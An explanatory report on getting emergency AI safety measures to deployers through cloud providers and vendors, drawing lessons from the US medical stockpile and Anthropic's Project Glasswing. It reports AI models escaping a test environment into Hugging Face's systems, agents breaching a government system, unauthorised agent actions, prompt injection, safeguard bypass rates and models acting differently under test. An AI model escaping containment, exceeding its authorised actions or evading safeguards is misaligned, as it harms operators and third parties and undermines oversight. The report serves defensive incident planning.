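# Planning how emergency safety measures reach AI deployers during an incident

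## What is sent to AI deployers in an emergency, and who stands in between

Emergency planning for AI deployers means working out how to get a fix, a limit or a stop order to every organisation that runs a dangerous AI model. Most organisations that use AI did not build it. A developer, such as OpenAI or Google, trains a model and decides how to release it. A deployer, such as a bank, a school or a hospital, uses the model in its own service or operations. There is usually at least one intermediary between them, which may be a cloud provider, a reseller, a software vendor or a model-sharing site.

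When someone finds a dangerous fault in a widely used model, thousands of organisations may be using it that day. Perhaps an update has made the model give wrong drug doses, or outsiders have found a wording that gets it to explain how to grow a pathogen. Some organisations reach the model over a network, some run copies on their own machines, and others bought a product and do not know which model is inside it. No single party controls every copy. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI in general runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that a responder would have to find all of it before shutting it down. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of economies that rely on the technology.

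### From the developer to a hospital

In an invented example, a hospital's doctors summarise patients' records with an AI tool bought from a software vendor. The tool sends each record to a model that a cloud provider runs under an agreement with the model's developer. Contracts differ in the details, but they usually divide powers roughly as follows.

The developer can change the model itself because it has the weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine the model's answers) and the staff and equipment to retrain the model or build a new filter for it. If the model ran on the developer's own servers, the developer could also stop it for everyone. Here the copy runs on the cloud provider's servers, so the developer, which may never have heard of the hospital, may have to send a corrected version and ask the provider to install it.

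The cloud provider can stop the model for one customer or for all customers by refusing requests. It can also put a filter in front of the model, or go back to an earlier version if it has kept one. The provider normally can't repair the model, because it didn't train the model and may have no right to alter the weights. Its customer is the vendor, and it may know nothing about the hospitals the vendor serves.

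The vendor controls the instructions that accompany each record, the features that doctors see, and the choice of which model to call, but not the model's weights. It can switch off the summary feature or send the records to a different model. It is also probably the only company in the chain that has a list of the hospitals and their phone numbers.

The hospital can stop its own use of the tool. An administrator can disable it, and managers can tell doctors to go back to reading the full record. For any lesser measure, the hospital only receives notice, and only if the vendor passes it on. Stopping may also disrupt the pharmacy or appointment system if either depends on the same connection. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to work out before an incident what they can isolate without disrupting live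 systems, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be.

Warnings have to travel up the same chain. A doctor may be the first to notice that the summaries leave out allergies, and her report must pass through the vendor and the cloud provider before it reaches anyone who can repair the model. Contracts should set out what each party owes the others at each step. An industry framework, the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), has a section on the responsibilities of providers and consumers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the computer security guidance that American organisations follow, heard about the same need at a workshop with more than 400 people. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants stressed that responders need clear responsibilities across vendors and a view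 of the systems in use.

### Hosted, self-hosted and open-weight models

The hospital in the example uses a hosted model, one that runs on servers the developer or a cloud provider controls and that deployers reach over a network. Delivery is easy in this case because a change on those servers can reach every deployer without any of them doing anything. Some may not notice the change.

Some hospitals will not let patient records leave the building, so the vendor may install a self-hosted copy of the model on the hospital's own machines. The developer can still write a corrected version, but someone at the hospital, or at the vendor if it has remote access, must install it. An instruction to stop also takes effect only when one of them carries it out. A hospital with a small computing staff might take days to make a change that a cloud provider could make the same afternoon.

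An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download, copy and alter. The term describes how the developer released the model, while "hosted" and "self-hosted" describe where a copy runs. A cloud provider can therefore host an open-weight model, and a bank can run a closed model on its own machines under licence. In an emergency, the developer of an open-weight model has no full list of the people who hold copies, and removing the file from a download site leaves every existing copy working. People also train these models further on their own data and share the results under new names, and a patch for the original may not work on the altered version.

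*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) bases one of its three emergency scenarios on a publicly released model whose users bypass its safeguards to develop biological weapons. A developer that hosts a model can block the bypass method on its own servers, but it cannot do so on copies that other people run from public weights. If a developer both hosts a model and releases its weights, a single fault requires a change on its servers, a message to the customers it knows and a public warning to users it cannot identify.

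### The measures

An emergency intervention is any measure sent during an incident to reduce harm. Researchers catalogued such measures in 2023 in a toolkit of "deployment corrections". Five terms describe most of what this section covers.

| Intervention | Meaning | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A change to a model, its filters or the software around it that removes or blocks a dangerous behaviour | The developer updates the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, so that it blocks a newly found wording that draws out instructions for a poison |
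| Restriction | A limit on who may use a model, how much, or for what, while the model keeps running | The vendor leaves the summaries on and switches off suggestions about doses |
| Rollback | A return to an earlier version of a model or its software | The summaries have omitted allergies since an update, so the cloud provider restores last month's version |
| Shutdown order | An instruction with legal or contractual force to stop running a model | The vendor invokes its contract and tells the hospital to stop running its copy by midnight |
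| Fallback system | What a deployer uses instead when the model stops: another model, simpler software or people | Doctors read the full record and write the summary themselves |

These measures are often used together. A vendor might restrict the tool within the hour, while the developer spends a week on a patch and the doctors switch to paper for the riskiest patients. Each measure has drawbacks. A rollback restores the earlier version's faults, and it is impossible if nobody kept that version. A shutdown stops useful work as well as the dangerous behaviour. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro that the sudden loss of a model could disrupt business processes overnight, and that a stop without clear standards could itself cause harm.

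A shutdown order also differs from a developer's decision to turn off its own servers, because the order goes to someone else, who must receive it, accept that it is genuine and act on it.

### What counts as an incident

Early official definitions came from computer security. SecurityWeek reported on a US government exercise that covered only events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of connected systems and information. That definition would cover a thief who copies patient records through the summary tool, but it would fit poorly if the tool omitted allergies without having been attacked.

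McGregor uses a wider scheme in slides for NIST on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. It covers accidents and malfunctions, where nobody intended the harm; security incidents, where the AI system is the target; and misuse, where someone deliberately uses the system to do harm. McGregor also counts misuse as a security incident when a hosted model answers a request it was meant to refuse.

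In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA added a further category, the control incident, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The document concerns AI agents, systems that take actions on their own in pursuit of a goal. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. A near-miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. The harm need not involve hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and the unauthorised movement of machinery.

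The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes open-weight models, fits that description. OpenAI (2026) reported that its own models had escaped the test environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and entered Hugging Face's systems. It also reported that Hugging Face's staff had detected and stopped them before the two companies' teams made contact. OpenAI later deactivated an internal research model that had taken part, but another company had to patch a flaw in its own software.

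No deployer was using the research model, so the case offers little evidence of how fast a warning travels from a developer to thousands of customers. It does show how quickly the power to act becomes divided among companies, since each of the three involved could repair only its own part. It also shows how a definition's wording could determine whether a law applies. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a structured test, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that a US shutdown bill still in committee in November 2026 would exclude events during such testing.

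The agencies' definition is too narrow to use alone when planning how to reach deployers, because it excludes actions that result from prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that an AI system will read. If a hospital's tool followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a referral letter, the agencies would not count that as a control incident, but the hospital would still need a patch or a restriction that day. A delivery plan would do better to cover any case, regardless of cause, in which a model in use is doing serious harm or is about to, and someone other than its developer must act to prevent it.

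### How ready anyone is

A year before the intrusion, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examined preparations for the gravest kind of case. It defines loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with consequences that could be catastrophic. The researchers found no shared criteria for detecting such an event, and experts did not agree on which abilities could lead to it or what the best warning signs would be. Detection depended on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with few outside checks, and a model may behave differently under test than in use. Open models were even harder to monitor because people can alter them with little oversight.

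RAND also found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Companies' published safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation. This gap probably matters most to the intermediaries. A cloud provider that receives an urgent message from a developer has to decide whether to cut off many paying customers, and without an agreed threshold it must debate that decision while the harm continues. Somani and colleagues judged that firewalls and malware detection were essential for containment but might not be enough, and that containment could fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

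Definitions have improved since then. NIST, NSA and CISA now give American companies a common description of a control incident and tell them to set indicators, criteria and severity scores in advance. The agencies still list a shared severity scale as future work, so RAND's complaint about thresholds still largely holds. The Hugging Face case supports that complaint. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June, after which OpenAI's on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

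Governments have also taken up the subject. By November 2025, California's Senate Bill 53, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and some companies' own policies mentioned loss of control, according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). China issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The US government's AI Action Plan, quoted in Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), called for incorporating AI into existing incident-response doctrine in the public and private sectors. NIST is considering guidance on misuse and malfunction alongside cyberattacks, though MeriTalk found no deadlines in NIST's road map.

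Containment has advanced less, at least among deployers. Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% lacked a tested way to shut down a running AI agent in real time. The company had forecast 60%, ITPro reports. Kiteworks has an interest in a high figure, and the survey covers only agents, but even a much lower figure would mean that many organisations could receive a shutdown order and have no rehearsed way to carry it out. Research has been slow to address this problem. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a literature still concerned almost exclusively with alignment and prevention.

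Most of the new guidance does not directly cover hospitals that use AI. The agencies wrote their practices mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and say only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers. They do ask companies to notify parties whose systems an agent has compromised. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they also ask companies to share lessons with developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers. A hospital whose vendor uses a faulty model may not belong to any of these groups. Slides from a May 2026 workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe information sharing as an exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. They describe incident reporting as formal notice to a government body, so neither channel would necessarily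 bring a warning to hospital staff.

Even direct victims have waited for notice. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach of an Australian government system by OpenAI's agents.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society where effort on AI security would do the most good. Incident playbooks suited to AI supply chains ranked third for cost-effectiveness but were not among the ten most important priorities. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, which is a reason to treat the rankings with caution. According to the paper, even when a fix exists, the difficulty of distributing it, fitting it into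 other systems, finding staff and paying for the work can delay or prevent its use. That account is harder to attribute to commercial interest.

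## What medical stockpile planning offers, and where software differs

Public health agencies have worked on a similar problem for more than 25 years. They must get a remedy to everyone who needs it by a deadline, through organisations they do not run. The main American tool is the Strategic National Stockpile, a federal reserve of medicines and medical supplies that Congress first funded in 1998. Auditors have examined it repeatedly, so its methods and failures are documented.

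### How the stockpile works

The stockpile exists for emergencies that exhaust state and local supplies. Its warehouses hold antibiotics, antiviral drugs, antidotes, antitoxins, vaccines and protective equipment, according to *Strategic National Stockpile (SNS)*, an overview by the US Department of Health and Human Services. The department does not publish the quantities or the warehouses' addresses.

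Release begins when a governor, a governor's designee or a senior health official calls a 24-hour operations centre to request supplies. The state does not need a federal disaster declaration. *Requesting SNS Assets*, from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that runs the stockpile, describes the next steps. Officials generally hold a conference call within 15 minutes. They ask what the threat is, where it is and how many people it may affect. If they expect to ship anything, they may also ask for delivery addresses, a contact with a mobile number at each site, and the hours each site will be staffed. HHS wants states to describe the capability they lack instead of naming a product, and it decides with other agencies what to release.

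The delivery target is under 12 hours from the federal decision to deploy. If the cause of illness is still unknown, the first shipment is a "push package" of ready-packed containers with a broad range of drugs and supplies, and more specific drugs follow. ASPR's *Stockpile Responses* reports faster deliveries in 2001, though these are the agency's own figures. Supplies reached New York City within 7 hours on 11 September, and anthrax drugs reached more than 50 sites within 5 hours after officials identified that threat. Supplying the whole country took longer in the 2009 influenza pandemic, when antiviral drugs went to 62 areas in 7 days.

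Victims of a nerve agent attack need an antidote within minutes, so twelve hours is far too long. The stockpile therefore keeps antidotes near the people who would use them, in a programme called CHEMPACK. It began as a pilot in three places in 2002 and became national in March 2008. ASPR's *CHEMPACK Program* lists 1,974 containers, most of them in hospitals or fire stations, and more than 90% of the population lives within an hour of one. ASPR's *CHEMPACK* lists about 1,330 locations. The HHS overview lists 1,960 containers at more than 1,340 locations, which is probably an older count. Each container can treat up to 454 or 1,000 people, depending on its type.

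Authorised local officials can open a container without asking the federal government. The stockpile still owns the contents, monitors them remotely and replaces them at the end of their life. This is pre-positioning, or placing supplies or tools, before an emergency begins, with those who will need them. People who live within an hour of a container may still wait longer than that for treatment. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) warns that most jurisdictions lack effective logistics plans, which may delay the containers' use.

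For most other supplies, federal agencies deliver to the state, the state distributes to local jurisdictions, and local health departments hand medicine to the public at "points of dispensing". Florida Department of Health's *Cities Readiness Initiative* describes indoor sites, drive-through sites, and closed sites that an organisation runs for its own people. Some counties enrol helpers beforehand. The City of Portland describes a county "Push Partner Registry" that includes private businesses and is meant to speed up antibiotic distribution.

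The 48-hour goal applies to this whole chain in large cities. It comes from a programme of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that began in 2004 with 21 cities and now covers 72 metropolitan areas. The 2016 version of CDC's *Cities Readiness Initiative* sets a goal of providing medicine to each city's "entire identified population within 48 hours of the decision to do so". The current page, CDC's *Cities Readiness Initiative (CRI)*, omits the 48 hours, but local departments still publish the figure, though they differ on whom it covers. Florida's page for Orange County gives the goal as 100% of the population, while the Florida Department of Health page for Miami-Dade refers to "the affected population". If an attack hit only one district, those two goals could differ by a million people or more.

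### The arithmetic of dispensing

Suppose a city must reach one million people in 48 hours and delivery takes the full 12 hours, leaving 36. The city must then serve about 27,800 people an hour, which requires 28 sites that each serve 1,000 people an hour, day and night. If a worker spends two minutes on each person, each site needs 34 workers serving people at any moment, or 952 across the city. The table shows how the number of sites changes with the time lost before they open and how fast they work.

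| Hours before sites open | Hours left | People per hour | Sites needed at 1,000 an hour | Sites needed at 500 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 41 | 24,400 | 25 | 49 |
| 12 | 36 | 27,800 | 28 | 56 |
| 24 | 24 | 41,700 | 42 | 84 |
| 36 | 12 | 83,300 | 84 | 167 |

Later delays increase the number of sites needed more than early ones do. Increasing the initial delay from 7 hours to 12 adds three sites at the faster rate, but increasing it from 24 hours to 36 doubles the number. The clock starts at the decision, so the goal excludes the time officials spend noticing the outbreak or arguing about what it is. Under an AI plan that copied this convention, a response could count as fast even if the incident had gone unrecognised for weeks.

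The dispensing calculation works differently for self-hosted models. A developer can put a patch on a download server minutes after finishing it, and ten thousand deployers can install it at the same time without queueing. The slowest deployer determines when the rollout ends, and more download sites would not help a hospital whose only technician is on leave. The calculation becomes useful again when deployers need help. If 1,000 of the 10,000 each need two hours with an engineer, the developer has 2,000 hours of work. Finishing in 36 hours would require 56 engineers on duty throughout, and few developers would have them available without planning for it.

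### Where the stockpile failed

*The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) reports that the stockpile sent out about 90% of its pandemic-related inventory in three shipments between 11 and 24 March 2020. The stockpile had adapted its plan from an influenza plan that allowed 28 days for three phases. The shipments included about 12 million N95 masks, roughly one for every 28 Americans, and by mid-March states had asked for millions of items that the stockpile did not have. The auditors called the distribution operationally effective, but they did not review how ASPR made its decisions, so their finding is little evidence of whether the right places got supplies first.

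Before the pandemic, the stockpile's purchases followed plans that focused on influenza and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and planners left masks largely to the commercial market. Hospitals kept little in reserve because they relied on frequent deliveries, and states had no stockpiles of their own. The law requires an annual review of the stockpile's contents, but the last review before the pandemic covered the 2016 stock. The interagency group that managed the reviews did not meet from 2018 to 2020.

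Money and upkeep also limited what the stockpile could hold. The GAO (Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the stockpile contained most of the recommended types of product but often too few of each. Officials blamed their budget, although HHS had committed nearly $5 billion to purchases between 2015 and 2021, mostly for anthrax and smallpox. Medicines expire, and every product the stockpile adds must later be replaced. ASPR's budget request for 2019 would have covered replacing expiring stock but not the new products needed to close every gap. When the stockpile took over medical equipment from another ASPR programme, the items were in unsecured locations and their records did not fit the stockpile's inventory system.

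Some of these weaknesses were already known. Official reviews of the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak had stressed the need for domestic factories able to meet demand for protective equipment. A four-day national exercise in August 2019 found the same weakness, and also found that participants were unclear about which federal agency did what. ASPR issued its report on the exercise in January 2020, the same month doctors reported the first American COVID-19 cases.

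The government changed the request channel in the middle of the COVID-19 response. States had been sending requests through their public health agencies to ASPR. On 19 March 2020 the White House put FEMA in charge of the federal response, and the auditors found that communication with the states broke down. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024) reports that during both COVID-19 and mpox, states and localities were unsure how to request supplies and from whom, which caused delays. Some Tribal officials also said they lacked facilities to receive and store deliveries.

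There is less evidence about the last step, in which local staff hand out medicine. RAND's *A Step Forward in Accountability for Public Health Emergency Preparedness* calls this step perhaps the biggest challenge in such an attack, and notes that the government had no standards for judging whether its spending had made cities better at it. Forty-eight hours is better read as a planning goal that cities have rehearsed than as proof that a million people can be reached in two days.

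### What carries over to AI deployers

The most useful idea is probably the push package, which lets doctors begin with broad drugs before anyone identifies the disease. CHEMPACK antidotes also work when nobody knows which nerve agent was used. Broad measures exist for AI too. For example, a hospital can switch off record summaries and go back to reading the full file without knowing why the summaries omit allergies. A plan can follow the same order by sending a restriction or a fallback system first, and a patch when one exists. The hospital needs to have the broad measure ready and staff who know how to use it.

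Planning for AI incidents can also borrow the stockpile's practice of naming recipients. An ASPR conference call covers who will receive the delivery, what number to reach them on, during which hours, and what authority they have to accept it. These questions would suit an AI incident with few changes, and a cloud provider or software vendor could collect the answers when a customer signs its contract. The deployer register, a list made before any incident that shows who runs which model and whom to contact, would serve the same purpose as ASPR's delivery contacts. It is much harder to compile, because a popular model may have tens of thousands of deployers, while the stockpile deals with a limited number of state, local and Tribal authorities.

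CHEMPACK also shows how to decide beforehand who can act. Local officials know when they may open a container, and they do not wait for a federal answer. A vendor's contract could similarly let a hospital's night manager disable an AI tool on her own judgement. If she turned out to be wrong, the hospital would face some inconvenience, but waiting for the developer to decide could do more harm.

Software plans also need priority groups, but for somewhat different reasons. Health officials ration drugs because there are too few of them. A developer can give every deployer the same patch, but it can't give every deployer an engineer. It may also want to send a change to a small share of systems first, in case the change does harm. Someone has to decide whether hospitals come before shops, and whether a vendor with 400 hospital customers comes before a single large hospital. The vendor is usually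 the better choice if it can pass the change on quickly.

Training and drills carry over most directly. The stockpile program trains about 4,000 state and local responders a year, and CDC reviews whether cities can carry out their plans. A deployer that has never stopped its AI tool will find out during an emergency which other systems depend on it. The 2019 exercise shows why drills should happen early. It took place about five months before the first reported American COVID-19 cases, and the HHS Office of Inspector General found that agencies did not have enough time to correct the weaknesses it exposed.

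### Where software differs

The stockpile is planned around scarcity, which hardly applies to software. By 2024 the CHEMPACK programme was no longer expanding. NPAIHB's *CHEMPACK Essentials Training* (2024), prepared for a Native American health board in the north-western United States, tells responders that no location can get an additional container unless another returns one. A developer can copy a new safety classifier ten thousand times for almost nothing, so it has no reason to build a central reserve that deployers must apply to, which would only add delay.

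The stockpile program also has a record of where its containers are, because it owns them. No developer has such a record for copies of its open-weight models. Patients usually want the antidote, and the stockpile's design doesn't address recipients who don't want the delivery. A deployer may want to keep its service running, and it has to install the change itself, test it against its other software and accept any loss of business. It can also refuse the change, unless a law or contract says otherwise.

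Every CHEMPACK container of the same type holds the same set of drugs, and human bodies respond to them in broadly similar ways. Deployers' versions of a model differ much more, so one patch may not suit them all. The stockpile can also schedule a drug's replacement because its expiry date is known, whereas a filter can stop working, without any visible sign, on the day the developer updates the model. A yearly review like the stockpile's would be too slow, so a developer would need to retest its prepared measures with each new release.

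Publishing a software patch can help attackers, whereas publishing an antidote's formula does not help anyone make a nerve agent. An attacker can compare the patched version with the old one, find the fault and use it against anyone who has not yet updated. Security researchers therefore often tell the software's owner privately and wait before they publish. But a private warning works only when the sender knows whom to warn, so the developer of an open-weight model may have to choose between a public notice that attackers will read and a private one that many deployers will never see. The developer can reduce the risk by announcing the broad measure early ("turn off this feature until Thursday") and publishing the technical details later, although a careful attacker may guess the fault from the feature.

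A defender of the stockpile comparison would point to March 2020, when the goods moved quickly and much of the trouble came from unclear roles, old plans, a change of command and recipients who could not take delivery. None of those failures depended on the goods being physical. An AI incident would involve the same kinds of organisation, with a developer in place of the federal government and vendors in place of the states, and they would probably make many of the same mistakes. On this view, AI planners can learn from the errors made with the stockpile.

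A critic would reply that the comparison leads planners to stockpile fixes when they should be building connections. Money would go into patches for faults that people can already imagine, much as the stockpile's money went to anthrax and smallpox, and the next incident would involve something else. The critic could add that a central store suits a sender that has transport and knows where to deliver, and AI has no equivalent of either. Maharaj (2025), in *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, draws on ecology to argue for many overlapping preparations at every scale, from one person to a country, with working human backups at each. She doubts that anyone would use an off switch without such backups, because the losses from stopping would be too great. The stockpile has moved some way in this direction, since ASPR's *Jurisdictional Stockpile Program* now helps states and localities keep their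 own stocks.

The critic has the better argument about the stockpile's contents. The defender has the better argument about the organisation around them, and a planner can copy the contact lists, local authority and drills with few changes. Software security is a better guide to the remedies themselves, and a recent experiment in that field tested giving software defenders something in advance.

### Project Glasswing

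In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, but did not release the model to the public. The aim was to let these organisations find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The programme was therefore pre-positioning for an emergency whose rough timing its organisers thought they could predict.

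Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners were to use the model for defence and share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

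On 2 June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet security requirements first, and that the new group covered power, water, healthcare and communications, which the first group had not covered well. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many were vendors whose code other organisations use. Giving priority to such vendors is defensible because one repair can protect thousands of customers, but it also makes a hospital's protection depend on whether its vendor was included.

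Outsiders can't fully check who got access. Anthropic declined to name the added participants, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). They included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Others spent two months lobbying for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. If the number is 200,000, the 200 participants in June were 0.1% of those who need them.

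On the same day, 2 June, a US executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before other "trusted partners" receive it. Developers can also choose those partners together with officials. According to Mondaq, the order contains no criteria for the choice. It tells the US cybersecurity agency CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, which suggests that officials had noticed such organisations tend to get them last. The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to help set priorities for repairing flaws and distributing patches.

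The early results resemble the stockpile's experience with local dispensing. According to the first progress report, posted on 22 May and also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. In a separate scan of open-source projects, Anthropic had reported 530 such flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write repairs. Like the Tribal officials with nowhere to store a shipment, they lacked the capacity to receive what someone else was ready to send.

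Anthropic gave other reasons for the low count. Most of the flaws were still within the usual 90-day period for private repair, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, still found something "fishy" in the data. He rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. Publishing the details before users update would help attackers, but withholding them prevents outsiders from judging whether the head start helped much. Anthropic partly addressed this by publishing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of the hidden reports, so that it can later prove what it knew and when.

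Organisations that controlled their own code did better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Companies that used Anthropic's public models to scan their own software patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These figures come from Anthropic and are not directly comparable, but they fit its explanation that a company can repair its own code faster than a volunteer can work through reports from strangers. A developer planning for an AI incident should expect a similar gap between deployers with their own engineers and those without.

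Access has widened since June. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reported that Anthropic let customers of its code-scanning product use the newer Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers, partly to get widely used projects patched. These credits address the bottleneck more directly than the original ones did. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic opened a verification programme in which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access, and it moved the Glasswing members into one of those levels. Applying for access is fairer than lobbying for it, but a small hospital without a security team still has nobody to apply.

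Glasswing is only a partial model for reaching AI deployers. Its members received a tool for finding faults in ordinary software, and they would need something else if the AI model they relied on became dangerous. The tool, Mythos, is also a hosted model, so members have access only as long as Anthropic provides it and the government permits it. In 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. A fire station can open its CHEMPACK container even when it can't reach Washington, and a hospital should have the same ready access to its instructions for stopping an AI tool and to whatever its doctors will use instead.

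## Preparing the interventions before an incident

Before an incident, a developer can build and test its emergency measures and agree with customers on when it may use them. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists 20 such measures in five groups: limits on who may use a model, how often, with which abilities and for what purpose, and shutdown. Developers can combine them, for example by letting outside auditors retrain a model while withdrawing that feature from everyone else. The list is for models whose developer or host controls access. O'Brien and colleagues consider most of the restrictions unenforceable on open-source models.

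### Four stages

O'Brien and colleagues divide the response into four stages, adapted from a NIST guide to computer security incidents. During preparation, a developer works out what could go wrong, decides which signs will trigger which measure, and agrees on fallbacks with customers whose services affect safety. Monitoring means watching the model in use and separating real incidents from false alarms. Execution starts with containment, such as disabling the account of a user designing a pathogen, then moves to remediation, which corrects the fault that let the user get that far. In recovery, the developer tests the repaired model, preferably with outsiders, restores service, and reviews why it missed the fault.

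One of their invented cases shows how a trigger can fire late. A model has begun to hijack other customers' requests. About 15% of its answers have nothing to do with the question, and the share rises to 30% over the next hour. An automatic trigger suspends the service for most customers once users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, but people see only about one in ten of the faulty answers because software receives the rest. If the 3% refers to all answers, users can mark at most 1.5% in the first hour, and the trigger fires only after the fault has doubled. A developer that tested this trigger beforehand would probably lower the threshold or count complaints only among answers that people read.

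Preparation also includes contracts. A contract that promises 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, so a vendor that stops a dangerous tool for an afternoon would break it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers include a clause permitting emergency measures, make exceptions to availability guarantees, and agree on refunds before release, so that cost does not push them to restore a dangerous model early.

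### From a cap on use to a full stop

A cap on use reduces harm that depends on volume. In another of the 2023 cases, a company raises the number of prompts that customers can send each hour, and people use the model to build agents that try to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the earlier cap for everyone except safety-critical customers it has listed in advance, such as emergency services. A cap does little against a user who needs only one answer, such as a recipe for a poison.

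Suspending accounts stops known offenders until they open new ones. A developer can also keep an allowlist of customers who retain access when it cuts off everyone else. Anthropic's verification programme for security teams is an allowlist with three levels. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten multistage hacking tasks five times each. With ordinary access, safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the lowest verified level, the safeguards blocked 46 attempts and the other four succeeded. At the middle level, they blocked none and 34 succeeded.

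Anthropic ran this test itself, on only ten tasks, but the results suggest that a developer can run one model with several settings, and could move a group of customers to a stricter setting in an emergency without altering the model. Allowlists can fail if attackers take over the accounts of listed customers. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, a company decides to cut off its listed customers as well for this reason.

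Developers can quickly stop a model from browsing the web, running code or calling other software, because these tools are separate from its weights. Removing an ability such as designing pathogens from the model itself requires further training and may not fully work. O'Brien and colleagues note that one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them.

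A rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. In the hijacking case, the developer checks each older model for the same behaviour before restoring it. A full stop can mean withdrawing the model from sale, cutting the power to its servers, destroying it, or keeping it offline until independent reviewers approve its return. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but few businesses could have come to depend on either so quickly.

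The times in the table are rough estimates, which a developer should replace with results from its own drills.

| Measure | Time to prepare | Side effects | Reversible? | Hosted copies | Self-hosted copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on use | Hours | Slows all heavy users | Yes, at once | The host sets it | Each deployer must set its own |
| Account suspension | Hours, but weeks to build an allowlist | Cuts off some innocent customers | Yes, at once | Works until offenders open new accounts | Works only if the software checks an account or licence |
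| Removal of a tool | Hours to days | Breaks services that rely on the tool | Yes | Works at once | The deployer or vendor must disconnect it |
| New safety classifier | Days to weeks | Blocks some harmless requests | Yes | Works once the host installs it | The deployer must install it and have the computing power to run it |
| Small patch to the weights | Days to weeks | May change unrelated answers | Yes, if the original weights remain | Works once the host installs it | Works reliably only on copies that match the tested version |
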